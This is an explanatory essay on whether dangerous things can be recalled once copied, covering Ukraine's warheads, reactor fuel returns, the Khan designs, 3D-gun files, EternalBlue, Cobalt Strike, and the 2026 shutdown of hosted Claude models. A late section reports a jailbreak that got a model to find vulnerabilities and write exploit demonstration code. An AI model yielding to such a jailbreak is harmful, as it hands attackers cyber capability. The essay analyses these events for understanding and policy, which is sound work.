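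So Ukraine had the warheads but could not simply use them, the same situation that coded locks were meant to create for American bombs in Europe. How long that would have lasted is disputed. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* reports that Western analysts estimated Ukraine could have broken the Russian codes and gained full control within 12 to 18 months. The estimate comes from archival research by George Bogden, which The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief* cites against the view that Ukraine lacked the technical means to operate the weapons. American officials at the time also thought Ukraine might be able to launch the missiles on its own, although they considered Russian warnings about this overstated. The estimate is at least plausible, because a Ukrainian factory had built the most modern of the missiles.

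Keeping the warheads in working order would have been much harder than breaking the codes. Shortly after independence, senior officers of the rocket force in Ukraine discussed with foreign and defence ministry officials what an independent arsenal would require. The warheads had a service life of no more than 10 to 15 years, which for many would end before 2000. They contained tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion but decays, so Ukraine would have had to make more. It also had no test site or data from Soviet tests. The officers expected the necessary industry to cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, at a time when the economy was collapsing.

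The Ukrainian government never mentioned this review in public. Pifer suggests that it may have wanted to protect its bargaining position, since Russia and the United States would have paid less for warheads that Ukraine had admitted it could not maintain.

### What Ukraine received

A first deal between Russia and Ukraine collapsed almost immediately in September 1993. The two sides disagreed over whether Ukraine had promised to transfer all nuclear weapons; one of Kravchuk's advisers had reportedly deleted the word "all" from the text. That November, Ukraine's parliament approved a resolution suggesting that the country had to eliminate only 42% of the strategic warheads. The United States then took over as broker, and the three presidents signed an agreement in Moscow on 14 January 1994.

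Ukraine received mainly nuclear fuel in return for its warheads. They contained highly enriched uranium, which is valuable because it can be diluted into fuel for power stations. Russia promised to supply fuel equivalent to the uranium in the strategic warheads, minus its processing costs. It also wrote off $400 million to $520 million of Ukraine's energy debt in return for the tactical warheads, which had already left the country. The United States promised at least $175 million towards destroying the missiles, silos and bombers.

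The agreement also dealt with who should go first. In the first ten months, Ukraine was to send at least 200 warheads while Russia sent fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. If either side stopped, the other could stop too. Russia's atomic energy ministry could not afford to start making the fuel, so Washington advanced it $60 million. The first 60 warheads left in March 1994, and shipments had to average about 70 a month to finish by June 1996. Kravchuk put the end date only in a private letter to avoid a fight at home.

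Ukraine also wanted protection from Russia. The Wilson Center's *Security for Disarmament* describes how Ukrainian diplomats tried earnestly but failed to get a legally binding commitment from the United States. American officials insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" suggested an obligation like the one they had to NATO allies. Ukrainian and Russian each use one word for both, so the Americans read a statement into the negotiating record specifying that it meant "assurances". In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it.

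Russia broke that promise when it annexed Crimea in 2014, and again with its full invasion in 2022. In 2023 Bill Clinton, who had pressed Ukraine to sign, suggested that the disarmament had been a strategic blunder, according to Shurkhalo's *'The Russians Worked Fast'*. In 1991 a few members of the Bush administration had wanted Ukraine to keep nuclear weapons as protection against a resurgent Russia, but nobody openly challenged Secretary of State James Baker, who wanted the weapons removed.

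The inherited warheads probably could not have deterred Russia in 2014. If Ukraine had started work on the codes at independence, it might have controlled the arsenal by mid-1993, but many of the warheads would have expired within a few years. To have a deterrent two decades later, Ukraine would have had to build new ones, probably under sanctions and perhaps under threat of attack. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Once Held 1900 Nuclear Warheads* puts the cost of maintaining the forces at over $1 billion a year. The critics' better argument is that Ukraine could have used a temporary arsenal to demand a stronger promise, though it is unclear whether Washington would have given one. Sinovets and Budjeryn found from archives and interviews that Ukrainian officials gave little thought to deterrence at the time.

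The recall of warheads from Ukraine succeeded because one government held them all, could not copy them and would soon have been unable to maintain them. It also wanted fuel, debt relief and good relations with the West more than it wanted the weapons. A government asked to disarm today has another reason to refuse, because it knows that Russia later invaded Ukraine.

### Thirty years of collecting reactor fuel

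From the 1950s, the United States supplied research reactors and fuel to other countries under its Atoms for Peace programme, and the Soviet Union ran its own version. Many of the reactors used highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is uranium with more than 20% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A government or terrorist group with enough HEU could try to make a bomb.

Both suppliers later tried to get the fuel back. Talks that began in 1999 identified more than 20 reactors in 16 countries with Soviet-supplied highly enriched uranium (HEU). The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, asked all 16 countries whether they would return their spent fuel, and 14 agreed. *Current Status of the Russian Research Reactor Fuel Return Program* (Bolshinsky, Dewes and colleagues, 2019) reports that by October 2019, 63 operations had returned almost 2,300 kg to Russia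 and cleared 12 countries of Russian-origin HEU.

The largest stocks still abroad were in these countries:

| Country | Russian-origin HEU in 2019 | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| China | about 240 kg | never answered the IAEA |
| Germany | 191 kg | spent fuel in storage casks |
| North Korea | about 42 kg | in irradiated fuel |

Belarus and Kazakhstan also had some left, so the programme had recovered at most about five-sixths of the total. One Kazakh reactor needed a new kind of fuel before it could stop using HEU, and engineers were still discussing the next steps in January 2026 (National Nuclear Center of the Republic of Kazakhstan, *Advances in IGR Reactor Conversion Program*, 2026).

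Since 1996 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has removed or confirmed the disposal of more than 7,350 kg of highly enriched uranium and plutonium from dozens of countries (NNSA, 2026). In 2022 the total was nearly 7,275 kg, equivalent to about 325 nuclear weapons according to NNSA's *45 kilograms of highly enriched uranium safely removed from Japan*. The total has grown by only about 75 kg in four years, presumably because the remaining stocks are small or their holders do not want to give them up.

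Political will can make a removal quick. Venezuela closed its research reactor in 1991 and kept the leftover uranium for 35 years. In 2026 an American-led team removed all 13.5 kg less than six weeks after its first visit to the site.

Most countries lost very little by cooperating. Engineers converted many of the reactors to low-enriched fuel, so scientists could continue their research without material suitable for a bomb. World Nuclear News' *Joint effort sees research reactor fuel removed from Venezuela* reports that the IAEA counts 111 research reactors and medical isotope plants that have switched or shut down. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that the isotope industry used 40 to 50 kg of highly enriched uranium a year around 2000 and now uses none. This programme replaced a dangerous material with a safer one that did the same job, whereas a gun buyback gives the owner money to spend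 on another gun.

### The Khan network's drawings

A bomb design is harder to recover, as the case of A. Q. Khan shows. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took designs for uranium-enriching centrifuges from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them in Pakistan's weapons programme. He later ran a network of engineers and traders that sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and that December Libya agreed to give up its nuclear programme. An American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of equipment and documents to Tennessee in January 2004, and a ship later brought much of the rest. Libya also surrendered drawings of a nuclear weapon, reportedly in bags from a tailor's shop in Islamabad. Analysts traced the drawings to a Chinese warhead of the 1960s.

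The recall of equipment from Libya went very well. Libya had hardly begun to run its centrifuges, and it wanted an end to sanctions. The drawings were harder to recall because the network had also put designs into electronic files.

Some of these files were on computers belonging to a Swiss engineer, Friedrich Tinner, and his sons Urs and Marco, who had worked for Khan. Swiss investigators found plans for centrifuges and nuclear weapons. David Albright, an American nuclear analyst, reported in 2008 that the plans included a design for a more compact and advanced weapon than the one in Libya's drawings. The Swiss government had ordered the files destroyed in November 2007, and IAEA experts supervised the destruction. The government argued that it could not safely keep bomb designs in a court archive.

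Destroying these copies removed one place from which the designs could leak, but it didn't prove that no other copies existed. A file can be copied without leaving a trace on the original computer, and the inspectors could examine only the machines they knew about. Whoever gave the designs to the network may also have kept copies. If 20 people had access to the files and each had an independent 5% chance of keeping a secret copy, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one of them did. The IAEA warned in 2008 that much of the network's sensitive information existed in electronic form, which made it easier to use and pass on.

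The Swiss authorities did not even destroy all of their own copies at the first attempt. Duplicates of some documents turned up in the federal prosecutors' archive in late 2008. The destruction also deprived prosecutors of evidence that might have helped them find out who else had received the designs.

### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

Even if a government cannot find every copy of a design, the design alone may not be enough to build a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi made the best-known case for this in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that making nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge, which would be lost when the designers died if they had stopped work and trained no successors. In their view, anyone who wanted the weapons later would have to reinvent much of that knowledge, even with the old documents.

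Their first evidence comes from wartime Los Alamos. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised a colleague not to join because he thought the work would be too easy once the plutonium was available. The first plan called for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had not expected.

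Later programmes also found the work hard, even with a design to copy. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, a collection of his essays that includes the argument, gives these approximate dates:

| Country | Programme began | First test | Years | Tried to copy an earlier design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | no |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | yes |
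| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | no |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | no |

The Soviet team had a detailed description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied at Los Alamos, but the team's leader said his scientists still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Britain had more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory. Britain still took as long to build a bomb as France, which apparently had nothing to copy. Pakistan reportedly got a proven Chinese design but still needed several years to master part of it. An American official compared the design to a recipe, which doesn't guarantee that a cook's first attempt will work.

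MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers. One estimated that the country had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Another interviewee had tried to put his knowledge into a classified textbook and failed.

Lack of practice seems to have weakened this judgment before. During a pause in testing that began in 1958, some senior staff left and their successors grew more confident in computer models. When testing resumed, one test showed that the models had badly underestimated how ageing affected some of the weapons.

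There are several good objections, many of which MacKenzie raises himself. Many of the designers opposed a ban on testing, which gave them a motive to stress that their skill was irreplaceable, although those who favoured a ban agreed with them about the skill. The designers also worked on sophisticated weapons that leave little room for error, and a crude bomb might need much less judgment. In a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi say that nothing in their research rules out a group taking short cuts and building a crude device fairly quickly.

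The dates in the table are also weak evidence, because each country had to produce its own uranium or plutonium as well as design a bomb, and we can't separate the years spent on each. When MacKenzie wrote in the 1990s, the first tests of the later nuclear states all seemed to have succeeded, which is surprising if the necessary skill is so hard to acquire from scratch. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs also made that step faster than it had. North Korea's first test, in 2006, fits his argument better, because the explosion was much weaker than planned.

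A country can also learn some of the skills elsewhere. Foreign cooperation on nuclear power made South Africa's engineers more competent, although it did not directly help their weapons programme. Engineers keep such training even if their country returns its reactor fuel. Laboratories can also buy machines and software to do work that people once did by hand. Iraq bought a lot of this equipment but still had no bomb by 1991, after some fifteen years. One reason was a shortage of skilled people, and another was that Israel had bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981.

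The evidence supports a modest claim, that missing skill slows a nuclear programme and makes it larger, which gives other governments more time to notice it. MacKenzie compares this effect to friction. It would be strongest after general disarmament, when nobody would still be practising the skill. It does much less to contain the Khan designs, because a buyer could hire someone who still had the skill. No government can erase the knowledge that the bomb works, and that knowledge makes a second attempt easier.

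### The same problem in biology

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, reached similar conclusions about biological weapons in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. She studied state programmes, including those of the Soviet Union, the United States and Iraq, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She found that their success or failure depended more on the skill of the staff and how well the organisation let them share it than on access to materials and written procedures. Soviet scientists had trouble moving production between sites even with written instructions, and needed help from experienced colleagues. Secrecy made things worse by keeping people from learning from one another.

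Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts to use biological weapons in the early 1990s killed nobody. In one attempt, it released a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax. It later killed people with a chemical weapon.

Tacit knowledge may matter more in biology than in nuclear work, because fewer other barriers stop an attacker. Even the most skilled bomb-maker needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments can count and guard. Biological materials are harder to control because they can reproduce, and much of the equipment has ordinary medical uses. But biology has become easier to automate since most of the programmes that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied, so tacit knowledge may now be less of a barrier.

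### Can an AI model supply the missing skill?

AI models might weaken this barrier too, even though they learn from documents, which record explicit knowledge. Much of what a beginner gets from an experienced colleague is answers to particular questions, such as why an experiment failed and what to try next. A model can answer such questions at any hour, and can combine hints from thousands of papers that no single expert has read.

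Tests of this kind of advice give worrying results. In 2025, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of practical laboratory problems whose answers are hard to find online. Expert virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. In a 2026 study by Scale AI and SecureBio, novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet.

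The effect on laboratory work has been much smaller. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. They spent up to eight weeks on harmless tasks that resembled steps in virus research. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the other group completed the main sequence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty range extended from a moderate decrease in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

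These results fit together if models can already supply much of the advice an expert would give, but novices still need practice to carry it out. However, the trial is weak evidence about today's models, which are far more capable than those of mid-2025. Novices may also have become better at using models.

A more direct test would compare novices who have a model with novices who have an experienced teacher. If both groups did equally well, the model would be providing skill that weapons programmes have had to pass on in person. MacKenzie and Spinardi's hope depends on such skill disappearing when people retire without successors. A model's weights could preserve it, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware could use it decades later.

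## Weapon files and hacking tools that were copied online

The Swiss government at least knew which computers held the Khan network's bomb designs. When someone posts a file on a public website, neither that person nor a government that later wants it back has a list of the people who copied it. The US State Department had this problem in 2013, when it tried to get the plans for a printable pistol off the internet. Other organisations have tried to make the copies harder to use instead of recalling them. After thieves took a hacking tool from American intelligence, Microsoft repaired the flaw that the tool exploited. The owner of a security-testing program has spent years shutting down the servers on which criminals run pirated versions.

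### The Liberator pistol

On 5 May 2013, Defense Distributed, a Texas group that promotes access to guns, posted the files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Almost anyone with a 3D printer could make one. Three days later the State Department demanded that the group take down those files and the files for nine other gun components, according to *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*. The department argued that letting foreigners download the files amounted to exporting weapons data without a licence.

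Cody Wilson, the group's founder, complied but said that removing the data from public access "might be an impossible standard" (Motherboard, *After 100000 Downloads State Department Orders 3D-Printed Gun Files Taken Down*). People had downloaded the Liberator files more than 100,000 times in two days. Most of those downloads came from the file-sharing site Mega, AIwire (2013) reported, and The Pirate Bay was also distributing the files. So the State Department had written to a publisher whose own site was not the main source of copies.

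The number of downloads only approximates the number of holders, since some people download a file twice and others delete it. But with even roughly 100,000 holders, at least one copy was almost certain to survive, and the files never left the internet. They were still on The Pirate Bay in 2016, and Defense Distributed now claims "millions of downloads" for everything it posted in 2012–2013 and again in 2018 (Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026)).

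The letter was more effective against unpublished files. Defense Distributed stopped posting new designs and applied for permission instead. The State Department took about two years to rule on most of them, and decided that six of the original files needed a licence, according to Lawfare.

### Why a court refused to let the group publish

Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the licence requirement violated its right to free speech. It asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have let it publish while the case continued. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused by two votes to one in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016).

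The majority reasoned that if it wrongly refused the injunction, the group would lose its rights while the case lasted, but if it wrongly granted the injunction, the group would post new files that a later ruling could not get back. Because those files "would never go away", a temporary permission would in effect be permanent. The group objected that the Liberator files were already available everywhere. The majority replied that the group had many more files ready to post, including some for parts of AR-15 rifles, so most of the possible harm had not yet happened.

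In her dissent, Judge Edith Jones pointed out that the supposedly temporary loss had already lasted more than three years. She added that in nearly forty years of export controls, the State Department had never acted against anyone for posting files online. Her objection shows a weakness in the majority's argument. Publishing almost any file is irreversible, so irreversibility alone would justify delaying a great deal of harmless material. The majority also needed evidence that the files were dangerous, but it mostly relied on the government's word.

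The federal government then changed its position. It reached a tentative settlement in April 2018, according to a court order reproduced by Docket Alarm, and agreed to let the group publish. The files went back up briefly that summer, until a federal judge blocked their online distribution nationwide. Defense Distributed responded by mailing the files to customers on USB drives.

### Where American law stands now

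The Commerce Department took over control of these files from the State Department on 26 May 2021. Under its Federal Register notice, *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021), publishers need a licence before they post a file online if software can turn it, with little or no extra work, into code for producing a gun or its frame. The rule was still in force in August 2026, according to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. It also covers files posted before 2021, according to International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction Over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021). The old Liberator files therefore formally need a licence too, but that makes no practical difference to a copy on a foreign server.

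The federal rule restricts exports, so it leaves Americans fairly free to share gun files with one another. Since 2020, Defense Distributed has run a screened download service that blocks people outside the United States.

Some states go further. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give files for printing guns to anyone in the state who is not registered or licensed as a manufacturer, and Defense Distributed now turns away most New Jersey residents too. New York passed a similar law in May 2026 that makes it a felony to distribute such code without gunsmith and federal firearms licences, according to Farrar's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*. The Reload's *New York Bans Digital Gun Files* (2026) adds that an unlicensed person who holds the files also commits a crime if he intends to make guns with them.

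Courts have not settled whether these laws violate the right to free speech. In February 2026 another appeals court, the Third Circuit, upheld the dismissal of Defense Distributed's challenge to the New Jersey law. Its ruling, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), holds that the First Amendment does not cover code that is purely functional, with no expressive purpose or use. But the court did not decide whether gun files are that kind of code. It upheld the dismissal because the group had not explained what its files contained and how people used them, even after a lower court invited it to.

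Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the ruling conflicts with a 2000 decision that treated encryption code as protected speech. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November 2026, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), and the justices have not yet said whether they will hear the case. Even a complete victory for New Jersey would mainly affect publishers who obey court orders. It could keep new designs off their sites but could not remove the old ones from anyone's computer.

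### EternalBlue: repairing the targets

An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in software to break into a computer. EternalBlue is an exploit that targets an old version of the Windows file-sharing system. According to Trend Micro's *Putting the Eternal in EternalBlue*, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked it, and many reports say it came from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had already published a patch, a software update that removes the flaw.

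| 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Microsoft releases the patch |
| April | the Shadow Brokers leak EternalBlue |
| 12 May | WannaCry begins to spread |
| late June | NotPetya begins to spread |

WannaCry and NotPetya were malicious programs that used EternalBlue to spread between computers. They infected computers at businesses and public services around the world, although the patch had been available for about two months before WannaCry and three before NotPetya.

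Microsoft's patch protects the computers that have it from EternalBlue, but it did not recover any copies of the exploit. Anyone who downloaded EternalBlue in April 2017 can still have it, and it still works on the machines it was written for if they are unpatched. Microsoft did not need to know who had copies or get their cooperation. It did need the owners of vulnerable computers to install the patch, but most of them had good reason to cooperate, unlike the holders of a stolen weapon.

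Many owners were still slow to patch their machines. About a month after WannaCry, Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, found 91,081 devices open to the exploit. This was about 4% of the 2.3 million it could see offering the file-sharing service, according to its *Analyzing Post-WannaCry SMB Exposure*. After NotPetya, Linux Today's *EternalBlue Vulnerability Scanner Statistics Reveal Exposed Hosts Worldwide* reported that users of a free scanning tool had found 60,000 vulnerable machines among about 537,000, or 11%. The two rates are hard to compare because the people who ran the free tool chose which networks to check.

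*EternalBlue 5 years after WannaCry and NotPetya* (Kopriva, 2022) reports that Shodan's count was down to 5,565 by July 2022. That is a fall of 94% in five years, or a halving about every 15 months. Kopriva notes that some of the 5,565 were decoys set up by researchers to attract attackers. But Shodan counts only machines that are directly reachable from the internet, so it can miss unpatched office computers behind a company firewall. Some of the decline must also come from owners discarding or disconnecting old machines, so the decline overstates how many people installed the patch.

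A much larger figure of around a million machines has also circulated, but according to Verdict it refers to machines still using the old version of the file-sharing system. That is a poor measure of vulnerability, since a patched machine can still use the old version. In Shodan's 2017 scan, 96% of the services supported the old version, but only 4% were open to EternalBlue.

Attackers kept using EternalBlue even as fewer machines remained vulnerable to it. A year after the leak, the security company ESET saw a spike in its use that was higher than any in 2017, according to Windows Report's *Windows 10 is still vulnerable to EternalBlue, the stolen NSA exploit*. ESET was counting attempts, though, and most of them may have failed. An attacker with a free exploit loses almost nothing by trying it on a thousand patched machines to find one unpatched machine.

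The attacks seem to have persuaded some owners to repair their computers. Shodan had also been tracking DoublePulsar, another tool the Shadow Brokers leaked, which gave hidden access to infected computers. It initially found about 100,000 affected services. The number fell slowly until WannaCry, then dropped sharply to 16,206 a month later.

Others could not easily install the patch. Trend Micro notes that the flaw affected equipment ranging from hospital machinery to office printers, which many companies have trouble keeping up to date. A hospital may have to wait for a scanner's maker to approve an update, or take the scanner out of service to install it.

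### Cobalt Strike: pursuing the servers

Security professionals use Cobalt Strike, a commercial program, to imitate an attack on a client's network and find its weaknesses. Criminals want it for the same abilities. They bought cracked copies of older versions, with the licence checks removed, on illegal marketplaces, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Attackers used a cracked copy against Ireland's public health service in 2021 and took over more than 80% of its computer system. Microsoft estimated in 2023 that criminals had used cracked copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices in two years.

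Fortra, which has owned Cobalt Strike since 2020, could not fix this problem with a patch. It improved the protections in new versions, but the cracked copies were old ones. The program also did not rely on a particular flaw in victims' computers that somebody could repair.

In April 2023 Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a security organisation for the health sector, announced a joint campaign against illegal copies of Cobalt Strike. A federal court in New York had given them an order to disrupt the servers and web addresses that criminals were using. Attackers who use Cobalt Strike normally control the infected computers through a server on the internet, and researchers can often recognise such a server by scanning for it. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* described the aim as removing the illegal copies so that criminals could no longer use them, and warned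 that the company would have to be "persistent".

The police joined in with a larger operation, mostly in late June 2024. Britain's National Crime Agency led it, according to Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot*. Investigators reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and 593 of them, or 86%, went offline. The method depends on the cooperation of companies that rent out servers, and the other 97 addresses were not taken down.

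### What the 80% measures

In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80% over two years. Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* also reports that the campaign against these copies had seized more than 200 malicious web addresses. Fortra did not publish the counts behind the percentage or explain how it counted, and it has an interest in reporting good news about its own product.

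The figure almost certainly covers only copies that Fortra could see running. It cannot include an unused copy on a criminal's laptop, which gives off no signal until he uses it. Criminals may also have learned to hide their servers better, which would lower the count without reducing attacks.

Faster takedowns alone could have caused much of the fall. At any moment, the number of illegal servers online is roughly the number that criminals set up each week multiplied by the number of weeks each one lasts. If they set up 100 a week and each lasts five weeks, a scan will find about 500. If takedowns cut the average life to one week, the scan will find about 100, which is 80% fewer, even though criminals are setting up just as many as before. Fortra says the average time from detection to takedown had dropped to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. It does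 not give the earlier average, so nobody outside the campaign can work out how much of the 80% fall came from faster takedowns.

Shortening each server's life is still worthwhile. An attacker who loses his server during a break-in may lose control of the computers he has infected, and he has to spend time and money replacing it. Some less capable criminals probably stop.

Others may use a different program. Security researchers reported in 2022, before the campaign began, that some attackers had taken up Sliver, a free tool with similar abilities, and Brute Ratel, a commercial rival. Fortra's count covers only its own product, so a criminal who switches to Sliver counts as a success. A better test would be whether attacks on hospitals and other victims had fallen, whatever tool the attackers used, but Fortra offers no figures on that. The campaign has probably made Cobalt Strike harder to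 abuse, but there is little evidence that it took the capability away from attackers.

In 2025, Fortra said it was still sending out notices, using automation to speed them up, and watching cleared sites in case the copies came back.

### What each method can do while copies survive

Removing copies works best before many people have them. After that, removal mostly affects casual users, as when a hosting site takes down an AI model. Someone who wants the files for the Liberator, a 3D-printed pistol, has to look a little harder, and publishers with a business to protect don't host them. But anyone who kept a copy can repost it in minutes.

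Repairing the targets gets around this problem, because a surviving copy of EternalBlue doesn't work on a patched machine. Success therefore depends on the share of machines that owners have repaired. Repairing 94% of them is a good result, though removing 94% of the Liberator files would not be. But this method requires a specific flaw, somebody who knows how to fix it, and owners who will install the fix. No comparable repair makes people immune to bullets. Even in computing, a patch stops only the exploits that depend on one flaw, and attackers can look for another.

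Defenders can disrupt the use of a copied tool or weapon file only if it involves something they can see and reach. Cobalt Strike's servers are on the internet, whereas a man who prints a pistol in his garage may attract no attention until he fires it. Defenders also have to keep up the effort, because the number of illegal Cobalt Strike servers could start to rise again within weeks if Fortra and its partners stopped.

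Some American states now want to block gun files at the printer. New York's 2026 law requires new 3D printers to compare each design with a library of gun parts and refuse to print a close match. California's governor signed a bill with the same aim, AB 2047, in September (*Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking*, 2026). New York's requirement will not start before 2029, and the state can delay it further if its experts decide that the technology isn't ready.

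The Association of 3D Printing supports both measures, but its head predicts that "it's not going to work", according to ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026). He expects people to alter the designs or print them elsewhere. A rule for new printers also wouldn't affect the more than 3 million that already exist worldwide, up from about 30,000 in 2012. Farrar worries that the software would block harmless objects, since many gun parts resemble ordinary pipes and hooks.

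It is hard to say how much gun crime the files have caused. American police reported to federal authorities that they had recovered about 1,600 privately made guns in crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, but the federal report did not separate printed guns from guns assembled from kits. In California, the number of home-made guns that police recovered in crimes fell by 37% between 2021 and 2025, although the Liberator files were online throughout and no printer-blocking rule was in force. One possible reason is that the federal government began in 2022 to require serial numbers on gun kits and to make buyers meet the same conditions as for a finished gun. If so, controlling the sale of metal parts did more to reduce the use of home-made guns in crime than thirteen years of trying to suppress the files.

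## Switching off a hosted model: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Nobody could remove the Liberator files from circulation because every downloader had a copy that worked without the publisher, whereas customers of a hosted AI model have no copy. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to restrict its two newest models, and within hours no customer anywhere could use either.

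### From launch to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, particularly against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

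At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. It required the company to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report that ran in News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Gizmodo reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply.

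The order left Americans free to use both models. But that evening Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling them for all customers to be sure of complying. It later explained that it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Its older models stayed online. Lutnick may have wanted this result. According to a reporter's post, *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the order meant the company could not offer the model, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." No other account confirms the exchange.

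Access came back in stages:

| 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | on general release | open to selected partners |
| 12 June | off for everyone | off for everyone |
| 26 June | still off | approved for listed US organisations |
| 30 June | controls lifted | controls lifted |
| 1 July | back worldwide | back, with talks on adding more partners |

The organisations on the June 26 list run and defend critical infrastructure, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick's letter also let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. According to 9to5Mac, he lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. By then Fable had been switched off for more than two weeks, after three days on sale.

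### How serious was the flaw?

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter did not describe a technical problem.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. In his account, a company that both Anthropic and the government trusted, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the flaw could make a cyber weapon operable and described the export controls as a reluctant last resort.

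Anthropic said the flaw was narrow. In Amazon's report, Fable had identified some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code to show how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic tested other models on the same material, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed none of the abilities that made Mythos unusually dangerous.

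The comparison with other models is the best evidence on either side, because outsiders with the report could repeat it. It comes from Anthropic, which had the most to lose, but the government has published no test results to contradict it. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

Three points favour the government. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so Amazon had little reason to exaggerate. A narrow jailbreak can be an early sign of a broader one, and officials who had just learned of this one could not be sure how far it went. Neither of Anthropic's two statements addresses Sacks's claim that the company turned down a request to fix the model or withdraw it.

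The government's motives are harder to judge because the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in a separate dispute, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. If those models were equally capable, switching off Fable did little to keep the capability from foreign spies.

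### Why one letter was enough

Anthropic never gave customers the weights. Customers sent requests over the internet and received answers, so when the service stopped they had nothing left to run. Some customers reached Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but that involved only three more companies, all large and subject to American law.

Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. If that many people had held copies of the file, there would have been practically no chance of recalling them all. Because Anthropic hosted the model, the recall depended on whether one company obeyed the order. Anthropic called the order disproportionate but complied the same evening. It had a lot to lose by refusing, since it had filed for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier at a valuation of more than $900 billion. A provider in another country might have ignored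 the order.

Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, much as New Zealand's police did not know who owned the banned guns. Owners in New Zealand kept guns because of the missing records, but a provider that cannot identify the right users can still cut off all of them.

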